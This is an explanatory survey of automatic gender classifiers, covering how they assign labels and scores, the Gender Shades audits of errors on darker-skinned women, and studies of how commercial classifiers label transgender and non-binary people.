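# Gender-classifier feedback for people the classifier was not built for

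## What a gender classifier measures

A gender classifier, also called an automatic gender recognition system, is software that assigns a gender label and a score to a face or a voice. Most systems work on photographs and offer two labels, "male" and "female". *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (Ng, Tay and Goi, 2012), an early survey, listed proposed uses in robots that address people as "Mr." or "Miss", surveillance systems that restrict a train coach or a hostel to one gender, and billboards that pick an advertisement to suit the viewer. Vending machines in Japan already used a customer's apparent age and gender to recommend drinks. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) observed that most commercial face-analysis services included gender classification by the end of that decade.

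Every gender classifier has an intended group, meaning the people whose data its makers trained and tested it on, or whom they had in mind. The software still labels anyone else in front of the camera, and its output looks the same for them as for the intended group.

### From photograph to label

Ng and colleagues divided gender classification into four steps, and *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) still describes it the same way.

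The software first uses a detector to find the face in the image and crops the picture to it. Even this step can narrow the range of people a system handles well. Ng and colleagues warned that a detector limited to faces looking straight at the camera will bias whatever data researchers collect with it.

The software then normalises the crop. It resizes the image, evens out brightness and contrast, and may rotate the face so that the eyes sit in a standard position. Some systems also cut away the hair and neck. Without normalisation, a classifier can pick up on incidental differences in lighting and size in its training pictures, which will make its test results look better than they should.

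The third step, extracting features, turns the picture into a list of numbers. Some older systems measured distances between landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. One that Ng and colleagues describe used 18 such distances, and another used 22 that a human operator had marked by hand. Other older systems worked from the pixels themselves, in one well-known case from images of only 21 by 12 pixels. A modern neural network finds its own features during training, which merges this step with the last one. No engineer chooses what to measure, and it is hard to know what the network relies on. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that researchers still have no clear account of which facial features carry the information, and that hairstyle seems to play a large part even in systems meant to analyse the face alone.

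In the last step, classification, the software converts the numbers into a label and a score. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells such a classifier as part of its image-analysis service Rekognition. A sample response in AWS's *detect-faces* documentation gives the coordinates of a box around a face, the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the gender "Male" with a confidence of 99.57 out of 100. The response does not specify what "Male" refers to, which depends on how the classifier was trained to assign the label.

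### Where the labels come from

During training, the software predicts a label for each of many thousands of photographs, compares it with the label already attached, and adjusts itself to reduce the mismatch. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases to find out who or what had attached those labels. Thirty-three of the databases had a gender label on every image, and the makers of only four explained how they had arrived at it.

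Where makers do explain how they labelled gender, the label usually comes from someone looking at a picture. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) paid three crowdworkers to judge each of 108,501 faces and accepted any answer that at least two of them gave. They then trained a model on the results and rechecked by hand the faces on which the model and the label disagreed. Because the workers could choose from only two genders, at least two always agreed, so a face that split them could receive the same label as one on which all three agreed. The research group AICIP, which made another common dataset, UTKFace, states that an algorithm called DEX estimated the gender of each face and a human annotator checked the estimate. DEX had learned from half a million celebrity photographs, which ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page describes as coming from IMDb and Wikipedia.

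A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict how people perceive faces. If the annotators took a man for a woman, training pushes the software towards "female" for his photograph and for photographs of people who look like him. The labels in the test set usually come from the same sort of judgement, so an accuracy of 98 percent means that the software's output matched the annotators' labels 98 times in 100. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 202,599 celebrity images, treats the dataset's "Male" label as a record of how people classified the celebrities from outside.

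Not all gender labels are based on appearance alone. Scheuerman and colleagues note that the makers of one benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament, also consulted names and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". The classifier's only input is still the picture.

### Three things the label could mean

Someone who reads "female" on a screen may take it to mean the person's sex, their gender identity, or how strangers see them. Sex can refer to chromosomes, hormones, anatomy, or the category an official registered at birth. Gender identity is the person's own sense of being a woman, a man, or not simply either. Strangers go largely by the shape of the face and what Quaresmini and Zanotti call gender expression, which covers clothing, makeup, hair and manner.

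For a cisgender person, whose gender matches the sex registered at birth, the first two meanings agree, and the third usually does too. A transgender person's gender does not match the sex registered at birth. A non-binary person is not simply a man or a woman, and many non-binary people also consider themselves transgender. For these groups, the three meanings do not all agree, so a single output can be right under one and wrong under another.

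AWS's documentation for developers gives the example of a male actor whom Rekognition might label "female" if he wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. The table lists him alongside four other people, all labeled "female".

| Person in the photograph | As a statement of sex registered at birth | As a statement of gender identity | As a statement of how strangers see the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
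| Male actor in a convincing wig | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Transgender woman whom strangers take for a woman | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Transgender man whom strangers take for a woman | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Cisgender woman whom strangers take for a man | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Non-binary person, registered female, whom strangers take for a woman | Right | Wrong | Right |

Developers who build a classifier for cisgender people with conventional looks do not need to choose between these meanings, since the choice almost never affects the result. Many researchers seem not to have chosen. Pennisi (2024) recounts in *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems* that Os Keyes reviewed the research literature on these systems and found that 94.8 percent of papers treated gender as binary, 72.4 percent as unchangeable and 60.3 percent as physiological.

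AWS tells developers that its gender prediction is based on physical appearance in a particular image and that they should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It recommends the feature for aggregate statistics, such as the share of women among a platform's users, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. Treating the prediction as a judgment of appearance is the most defensible reading of what the software does, but strangers disagree about how people look. For *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers generated faces designed to look male, female or neutral and asked participants how masculine and feminine each one appeared. Some participants found the "male" face relatively feminine, some found the "female" face relatively masculine, and they read the neutral one in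 every possible way. The researchers therefore used each participant's own rating instead of the intended label. For many faces, strangers' opinions vary, and the range depends on which strangers are asked.

The spread matters to people who care about passing, which means being seen as the gender they present as. Not all transgender people want this. Anyone who does has a reason to want what a classifier approximates, which is other people's judgment of their gender.

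### Scores, thresholds and rates

The score is the number the classifier attaches to its label. AWS uses a scale from 0 to 100, but most researchers use 0 to 1. With two labels, the scores normally add up to 1, so a face that gets 0.80 for "female" gets 0.20 for "male". The classifier learns to produce scores by fitting its training labels, and it can be wrong far more often than the scores imply, especially on faces unlike those it learned from. A score of 0.80 for "female" therefore need not mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a woman.

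An operator who has to act on the score picks a threshold and accepts the label if the score is above it. Suppose an operator wants to confirm that three people are women, and their faces score 0.97, 0.80 and 0.55 for "female".

| Score for "female" | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.80 | Accepted | Refused |
| 0.55 | Accepted | Refused |

If all three are women, the lower threshold gets every case right and the higher one rejects two of them, even though the faces and the software are the same. If the face at 0.55 belongs to a man, the lower threshold wrongly lets him through, while the higher one stops him but also rejects the woman who scored 0.80. No threshold avoids this trade-off unless the scores separate the two groups cleanly. The think tank ITIF (2019) quotes Amazon's advice to use a 99 percent threshold where errors could harm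 people, which none of these three faces would meet.

The operator decides what happens after a refusal. It may lead to a request for a second photograph, a locked account, or human review. Rekognition customers can route low-confidence predictions to human reviewers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, but a reviewer who has only the photograph is also judging a stranger by their face.

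The true positive rate is the share of people in a group who receive the label counted as correct for them. In the example with three women it is 3 out of 3 at the lower threshold and 1 out of 3 at the higher. In symbols, for the label *i* and the group *j*, it is

P(Ŷ = *i* | Y = *i*, A = *j*),

where Ŷ is the classifier's label, Y the correct one and A the group. Kärkkäinen and Joo use this expression to define one standard of fairness: the rate should be the same in every group. The formula is only as good as its Y. In their tests Y was again the judgement of crowdworkers, and anyone who put self-reported gender in its place would be measuring something else with the same equation.

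Calibration means adjusting the scores to match an outside measure. An operator might collect a hundred faces that score close to 0.80, show them to human judges, and find that the judges answer "woman" 60 percent of the time. The calibrated score for those faces is then 0.60. If the operator had instead asked the people in the photographs about their own gender, the calibrated score might have been 0.90. Both calibrations would be correct for the measure they used. A calibration based on one group may also fail on another, for the same reasons the classifier may.

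### Errors that more data can reduce, and errors it cannot

Suppose a company trains a gender classifier on staff photographs from offices where hardly anyone is over fifty. A gym then uses it on a 78-year-old woman, and it labels her "male". The company adds several thousand photographs of older women and retrains the classifier, which then labels her "female". The first label was a transfer error. Such errors occur because the people being classified differ from those in the training data, and better data can reduce them.

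Although the example is invented, real classifiers show the same pattern. Ng and colleagues cite a test on 12,964 face images in which the classifier misjudged a disproportionate number of elderly women and young men. The clearest evidence that better training data can help comes from Kärkkäinen and Joo, who trained the same type of network on several datasets and tested each version on photographs from sources that none of the datasets had used, including tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela. The version trained on the narrowest dataset had a 32 percent accuracy gap between men and women. The version trained on their own racially balanced dataset had gaps below 1 percent, both between men and women and between white and non-white faces. The amount of data does not explain the result, since a version trained on only 9,000 of their images beat one trained on CelebA's 200,000.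 Kärkkäinen and Joo suspected that skewed data also caused commercial classifiers to do worse on women and on darker-skinned people.

Suppose that Robin, who is non-binary, joins the same gym. The software returns "female" with a score of 0.91, but "male" would also have been wrong. Training it on ten million more photographs with the same two labels could only change which wrong answer Robin gets. This is misclassification by design, an error that more data cannot remove because no available label fits the person or because the trait cannot be read from the input.

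The second half of that definition also limits what a third label could fix. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a project to label the people in a very large image collection, concludes that visual cues are generally inadequate for telling whether someone is non-binary. Human annotators of an earlier dataset could choose "nonbinary" but did so for fewer than 1 percent of their labels. The obstacle is as much logical as technical, because a classifier gives the same output for the same picture. If two people look alike in a photograph but have different gender identities, it must be wrong about at least one of them. More data can only bring it closer to the best guess that appearance allows. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) describes training more than 2,000 models. The choice of training data made a great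 difference, but none of the models could distinguish gender identity from physical appearance.

The kind of error can depend on what the operator meant to measure. Suppose the software labels a transgender man "female". If strangers see him as a man, and the operator wanted to know what strangers see, the classifier has made a transfer error, and training it on photographs of more transgender men might well correct it. But if strangers see him as a woman and the operator wanted to know his gender identity, the software has worked as trained, and the mistake was using it for that purpose. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker found that commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people, but an error rate alone can combine both kinds of error.

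### Telling the user and asking the user

Information can also pass between the system and the person it classifies, in either direction. In score feedback, the system shows the user a score, such as 0.80 for "female" on their photograph. In user correction, the user supplies the right label and the system drops the wrong one. The "feedback" in the title of Quaresmini and Zanotti's paper refers to user correction. Their design displays the predicted label and lets the user confirm it or enter another.

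Correction and score feedback suit different problems. Correction can give Robin the right label even if the classifier doesn't improve, as long as the system accepts "non-binary" as an answer. Quaresmini and Zanotti concede that correction will not serve everyone, since some people reject being classified by gender under any label. Score feedback would not help Robin, who would only see the same mistake with a number attached. It may help a transgender woman who wants to know whether strangers will see her as a woman, but only if the score tracks how strangers judge people like her. She can't assume that it does if the classifier was trained and tested on other people.

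## Darker-skinned women and the Gender Shades audits

The best-documented transfer errors in gender classification are those that commercial classifiers made on darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such classifiers in 2017. The worst mislabeled more than a third of the darker-skinned women, while each mislabeled less than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men. Those rates are out of date, because the companies replaced the software within about a year and some have since stopped offering gender labels. The case is still worth studying because researchers measured the same companies' products before and after the repair.

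Earlier tests could hardly have caught the problem. In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that classifiers did worse on women than on men, but it used country of origin as its only measure of ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. In 2012, Farinella and Dugelay concluded that ethnicity had no effect, but they had sorted faces into only two groups, Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

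### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru began with two existing benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare their software. NIST released IJB-A in 2015 with geographical diversity as an explicit aim, and Adience, from 2014, was used for gender and age classification. One of the two researchers graded each person's skin from one photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of the 500 people in IJB-A and 86.2 percent of the 2,194 gradable people in Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of Adience and 4.4 percent of IJB-A, so a classifier could get all of them wrong in IJB-A and still reach 95.6 percent accuracy.

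They then built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and most of their people have either fairly dark or fairly light skin, which makes it easier to sort faces into two groups. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the set. The portraits are easy to classify because the sitters face the camera in similar poses, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

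Gender Shades graded skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. Skin type also affects the photograph, since default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. The paper used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) and which dermatologists use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators graded the portraits, and a dermatologist then settled the final grade. Types I to III counted as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". Merging the grades reduces the effect of one-grade errors, which are a real risk when the grader has only a photograph. The scale is also skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

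### The errors of 2017

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems do better on people from the region where the systems were developed. None of the three companies had published its classifier's accuracy on a gender benchmark or described its training data. The table gives each classifier's error rate for each group.

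| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The last column amounts to an accuracy of about 88 to 94 percent, which a company could have advertised. But darker-skinned women, a fifth of the test set, accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. Testing by skin type alone or by gender alone would also have understated the problem. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so averaging its results for all darker-skinned people would have made its performance on darker-skinned women look far better than it was.

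The paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of "female" labels that are correct, but the counts only work out if the error rate is one minus the true positive rate. On that reading, IBM's classifier was wrong about roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. The paper's text also uses the figures this way.

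Only IBM's classifier returned a score with its label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. An operator who set a threshold of 0.9 would therefore probably have turned away some darker-skinned women whom the software had labelled correctly. Microsoft and Face++ used fixed thresholds that their customers could not change.

Image quality can't account for most of the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits matched the European ones in resolution and the parliament had the widest spread of skin types. There Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but got 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. Face++ got 36.0 percent of darker-skinned women wrong, and IBM 33.1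 percent. The comparison is small, since only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin.

### The repeat test of 2018

The three companies received the results in December 2017, and the press reported them in February 2018. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Kairos was a small firm whose classifier the women-only app Giggle used on applicants. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups each classifier handled worst and best.

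| Company | Gap in 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 percent, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This disparity was hard to see from their overall error rates, which were 8.66 and 6.60 percent.

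The speed of the repair is good evidence that most of the 2017 errors were transfer errors. Microsoft nearly closed the gap in about a year on the same faces and with the same two labels, so nothing in a photograph of a dark-skinned woman makes the task impossible. Overall error also fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the better results for darker-skinned women did not come at other people's expense. IBM and Microsoft both stressed training data when they announced their updates, but neither disclosed enough for an outsider to separate the effect of new data from that of other changes.

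It is harder to tell how much publicity contributed to the improvements. Amazon and Kairos performed in 2018 much like the named companies had in 2017, which would fit if being named had prompted the repairs. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and five companies are a small sample.

A confidence threshold can greatly reduce a classifier's reported error rate. IBM announced an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the faces that scored above 0.99, while the auditors accepted whichever label scored higher. IBM's rate therefore leaves out the women whom the software is less sure about, and whom an operator would have to refuse or check by hand.

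Collecting more varied training data also raises problems of consent and cost. After the audit, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face dataset. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sony AI test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented and most of whom described themselves. Collecting the images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The result is a good test set, but training a classifier takes far more images.

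### The same companies on other faces

A company could do well on the *Gender Shades* audit by training its classifier on the same portraits of parliamentarians. The portraits are on government websites, and *Gender Shades* describes the set well enough for anyone to reassemble it. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) warned that commercial developers might in effect have trained on these pictures. They tested newer versions of Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers on the portraits and on MORPH, a large collection of police mugshots that sorts people by race instead of skin type. For comparison, they trained their own classifier on 466,256 images from eight public datasets, none of which included the portraits. The table gives the percentage of women each classifier misclassified.

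| Classifier | Darker-skinned women, portraits | Lighter-skinned women, portraits | Black women, mugshots | White women, mugshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.1 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 3.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues' own | 19.6 | 2.7 | 17.2 | 7.8 |

If the classifiers had merely memorised the portraits, their error rates on the mugshots should have risen back towards those of 2017. Microsoft's did not rise at all for Black women. Amazon's rate for Black women was about double its rate for the darker-skinned parliamentarians, but its rate for white women doubled too, so the mugshots may have been harder for its classifier. Most of the improvement therefore looks real. The gap had shrunk, but both companies' classifiers still misclassified Black women more than three times as often as white women.

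The bottom row matters for anyone who builds a classifier at home. It shows that in 2021 a competent team could train a classifier on half a million public photographs, reach 96 percent accuracy on its own validation images, and still have nearly the same error rate for darker-skinned women as Microsoft's classifier had four years earlier.

The classifiers also misclassified some of the same people repeatedly. Amazon's classifier mislabelled every available picture of 65 of the 5,929 Black women in the collection, and Microsoft's did so for 30. An operator who asks for a second photograph after a refusal would do little to help these women.

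### Which features cause the errors

Buolamwini and Gebru had cautioned that dark skin might not itself be the cause, since it may go together with face shapes or gender presentations that the training data lacked. Qiu and colleagues report that Muthukumar and colleagues, using a similar set of faces, found that skin type on its own had very little effect on the label. Muthukumar and colleagues suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered more, along with lip and eye makeup. Qiu and colleagues looked at some of the mugshots that all three of their own classifiers got wrong and noticed unusual hair length and poor exposure.

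Later work also suggests that hair affects classification. Xiang and colleagues gave their photographs to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and compared its labels with people's own pronouns. CLIP was most accurate for people whose hair fit gender stereotypes and often mislabelled others, such as long-haired people who use "he". In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) varied how tightly they cropped pictures around the face. With a tight crop, the model MMaDA-MixCoT labelled 91.9 percent of men correctly but only 68.5 percent of women. With a looser crop, the difference almost disappeared.

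Facial expression may also affect accuracy. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested free classifiers on computer-generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, correctly classified 68.7 percent of the "happy" women and 11.3 percent of the "unhappy" ones, but at least 98.5 percent of the men whatever their expression. The researchers counted a label as correct if it matched the gender they had asked the image generator to draw, and the generator may have given its unhappy women more masculine faces.

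If the software relies mainly on features like these, adding darker-skinned women to the training data helps mainly by widening the range of faces, hair and makeup that it associates with "female". A lighter-skinned woman with cropped hair and no makeup may then be misclassified for the same reason, and an audit by skin type would not reveal this.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Many people now put such questions to general models that take both images and text. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four of them on images from two collections of videos, using 120 samples for each group. On the older collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded by newer models, correctly classified 94.2 percent of women and 99.2 percent of men. Google's smaller Gemma 3n did slightly better on women than on men. A good result on one set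 of faces still doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal was 95.4 percent accurate overall on the older collection but 48.8 percent accurate on the newer one, which is about chance.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas used about 2,000 faces from FairFace, a racially balanced dataset. With the tight crop, three standard models showed gaps between women and men of about 1 to 3 points, in both directions. Some models of a newer type, which fill in an answer's words in several passes instead of writing them in order, showed much larger gaps. Two favoured women, by 10 and 13 points, and MMaDA-MixCoT favoured men by 23.

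The better general models are wrong about women a few percent of the time, far less often than the 2017 classifiers were about darker-skinned women. But the general models' figures are averages over all women, and *Gender Shades* showed that such averages can hide higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Gemini's 94.2 percent corresponds to 7 errors among 120 women. If half of those women had darker skin and all the errors fell on them, their error rate would be nearly 12 percent.

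Measuring the gap by skin colour is still laborious because somebody has to grade the skin, and Elobaid notes that even trained dermatologists agree only moderately. Software cannot yet replace human graders. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that most general models chose the right one of six skin tones only 40 to 50 percent of the time and leaned towards the lighter ones. An auditor who relied on them would count some darker-skinned women as lighter-skinned, and the measured gap would probably be too small. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) provides 42,313 images of 3,564 people, graded on the ten-tone Monk scale, and a model built for grading skin tone. It used that model to check widely used face datasets and found that their skin tones were still substantially out of balance.

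Commercial classifiers can still fail groups that no well-known audit has covered. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's gender labels. Both classifiers correctly labeled 85 percent of the men with Down syndrome, compared with 94 percent of other men for Amazon and 97 percent for Clarifai. Amazon advises using a 99 percent confidence threshold where errors could do harm, but when the researchers counted only predictions at or above that level, the accuracy gap between people with and without Down syndrome grew to 24 percentage points for Amazon's classifier and 15 for Clarifai's.

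## Commercial classifiers tested on transgender and non-binary people

The *Gender Shades* audits did not record who was transgender, so they could not show how the same products classified transgender people. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) called for an audit that would show this. Scheuerman and colleagues published one the next year in *How Computers See Gender*, and researchers still rely on its figures.

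### Seven hashtags and four classifiers

Scheuerman and colleagues took their photographs from Instagram, where people had already described their own gender. Seven queer, transgender or non-binary acquaintances suggested terms, and the researchers picked seven that were common as hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer (used by people who don't fit the conventional categories) and #agender (used by people who have no gender).

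The researchers collected 350 photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face with at least three quarters visible, which made them easier to classify than ordinary snapshots. They ran the pictures through software from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" for #man and #transman. The table gives the true positive rates in percent.

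| Classifier | Women | Men | Trans women | Trans men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 |

The other three hashtags have no column because none of the classifiers was designed with a label for them. The classifiers were therefore certain to misclassify all 1,050 of those photographs, so the researchers set the rate of correct classification at zero without counting.

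Among the other groups, the classifiers mislabelled about 2 percent of the women and men, 13 percent of the trans women and 30 percent of the trans men. *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, CU Boulder's own summary, put the error rate for a transgender person at more than one third. Only Amazon's error rate for trans men was that high. The overall error rate across all four classifiers and both trans groups was 21 percent.

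Amazon's and Clarifai's classifiers mislabelled similar numbers of the 700 photographs of trans women and trans men (167 and 163), but four fifths of Amazon's errors were on trans men, while Clarifai's were split almost evenly. Amazon's classifier also did worse on men than on women, while Clarifai's did the reverse. Amazon's probably favoured "female" in doubtful cases and Clarifai's favoured "male". If so, changing the threshold between the two labels would help one group of transgender people at the expense of the other. IBM's classifier made only 120 errors on the same 700 photographs and did about as well as the others on everyone else, so at least some of its competitors' errors were avoidable.

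The scores gave users little warning of errors. Clarifai's classifier was the only one to mislabel a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, with a score of 0.951. For another young woman, standing next to a statue, it scored the two labels at 0.500002 and 0.49997 and returned the first. An application that read only the label would have missed how close the scores were. Amazon also sold software that tags the contents of pictures, and for one photograph this software scored "female" at 0.612 while Amazon's face classifier scored it at 0.992. Amazon had evidently trained the two products separately, and customers could not tell which score to trust.

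### What a hashtag can establish

Unlike most face datasets, hashtags record what people call themselves, but only roughly. A trans man may well tag his picture #man, so the #man and #woman groups may include transgender people, although CU Boulder described both groups as cisgender. Some people who post under #transwoman are also non-binary, and many of the posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags.

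The sample doesn't represent transgender people in general either, because someone who tags a selfie #transman has chosen to be openly trans. It leaves out trans men who pass and don't want others to know they are trans. If such men are common, the classifiers do better on trans men than the table suggests. The sample also leaves out people who are afraid to post, and they could shift the rates the other way. Scheuerman and colleagues did not grade skin tone, so the test can't show whether darker-skinned trans women face both kinds of error at once.

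With 350 photographs in a group, chance alone could move a rate near 70 percent by about 5 points in either direction. Clarifai's lead over Microsoft on trans men is therefore too small to rank it higher. The paper's text names Microsoft as the best on this group, though the paper's own counts put Clarifai ahead. The 27-point gap between men and trans men is far larger than chance would explain.

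The test's most serious gap is that no human judges looked at the pictures, so the rates can't show how many of the mistakes were transfer errors. Some cases do look like transfer errors. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, apparently of testosterone. Amazon's labelled a shirtless trans man with scars from chest surgery "female", while the other three classifiers labelled him "male".

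### Were the labels wrong?

Some readers denied that the classifiers had made mistakes. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article in The College Fix, a conservative American news site about universities, interpreted the software as detecting sex from facial structure, noting that women tend to have rounder and softer features than men. On this view, a classifier that labels a trans man "female" is correct, and the researchers should have scored it against sex rather than gender identity.

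The objection is right that an error rate depends on what the label is supposed to mean, but the results don't fit the claim that it means sex. If it did, labelling a trans woman "female" would always be an error. The four classifiers produced 2,800 labels for trans women and trans men. If the hashtags are accurate, 2,210 of those labels matched the person's gender and 590 matched the sex registered at birth. As sex detectors, the classifiers were right about transgender people 21 percent of the time, which is much worse than the record the article defended. They were also unreliable on men who aren't trans but look unconventional. When Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted his own picture, half of the systems labelled him "female".

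A better defence of the software is that it labels appearance. If so, an unknown share of the 30 percent were not errors. Scheuerman and colleagues counted all of them as errors because they compared the labels with people's own account of their gender, and their figures are sound for that purpose.

Most vendors did not state which trait their software labelled. Scheuerman and colleagues examined the documentation of ten services, eight of which classified gender. Seven of the eight returned "male" or "female", words for sex, usually under the heading "gender". Only Clarifai called the attribute "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". Developers who bought one of the other seven had to guess which trait the label described, as did anyone their applications turned away. Vendors, operators and users can all interpret the label differently, as happened at the women-only app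 Giggle, where a classifier admitted a transgender woman and a person later removed her.

### The definition of gender in the research

Keyes traced the problem to decisions that researchers make before training a model. Keyes reviewed 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition, the field that includes face classification, and found that nearly all treated gender as binary and most treated it as unchangeable. Among the papers mainly about gender, 82.1 percent also treated it as a matter of physical features.

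A research team that defines gender this way will see transgender people as odd data rather than as a group its software handles badly. In one paper Keyes quotes, the researchers found a picture tagged "female" and wrote that they suspected it showed a man in a wig. They don't seem to have considered that the tag might be right.

Some of Keyes's coding is based on weak evidence. Keyes coded one paper as treating gender as unchangeable because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", but age changes. The figure for binary gender is more reliable, since researchers usually stated that they used two categories. The review covered academic papers, not commercial products, though the companies also offered two labels.

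Keyes then read 12 papers by researchers who had used gender classifiers, mostly to study social media. None mentioned transgender people or any limit in how the software defined gender. One team checked Face++ against Twitter profiles in which users described themselves with words such as "mother" or "husband". The software agreed with 82 percent of the women and 86 percent of the men. Most of these users were presumably cisgender, so the result illustrates that ordinary profile pictures are harder to classify than the tidy faces in most tests.

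The harm a classifier's error causes depends on how the operator acts on the result. Some of the papers proposed classifiers for bathrooms and changing rooms that would alert an operator when someone of the wrong gender walked in. The operator might then ask a trans woman for identification, make her leave or call the police. Keyes pointed out that people already call the police on transgender people in bathrooms, and that an automatic alert would make this routine.

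Keyes argued that adding transgender people to the training data would not solve the problem. Researchers had tried it, and it worked in a technical sense. But the software still assigns a gender to someone who never asked for one, and being transgender means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes precedence over what others assign. Keyes called an inclusive system of this kind "a contradiction in terms". The argument would apply even to a classifier that was always right. Because it depends on the absence of consent, it has less force against a tool that people choose to use on their own faces to learn how others might see them.

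### Thirteen interviews

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham held telephone interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, and described possible uses of gender classifiers in marketing, security and robots.

All 13 thought that a wrong label from a machine could do harm, but they disagreed about how it would compare with a wrong label from a person. Seven thought it would be worse. Several of them reasoned that people regard computers as objective, so a machine's mistake would feel like a measurement. Another said that people, at least, can be corrected. Quaresmini and Zanotti later tried to remove this difference by letting users correct the machine. Three thought the harm would be the same, because people design the machines. The remaining three thought it would hurt less, and one of them said she would just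 conclude that the machine was stupid.

None of the 13 interviewees could think of a benefit to the people being classified. The result is striking even for a small group recruited largely through Facebook and personal contacts. But the interviewers' examples were systems that classify customers, travellers or passers-by, usually without their asking, so we can infer much less from the answers about what transgender people would think of a classifier they had sought out.

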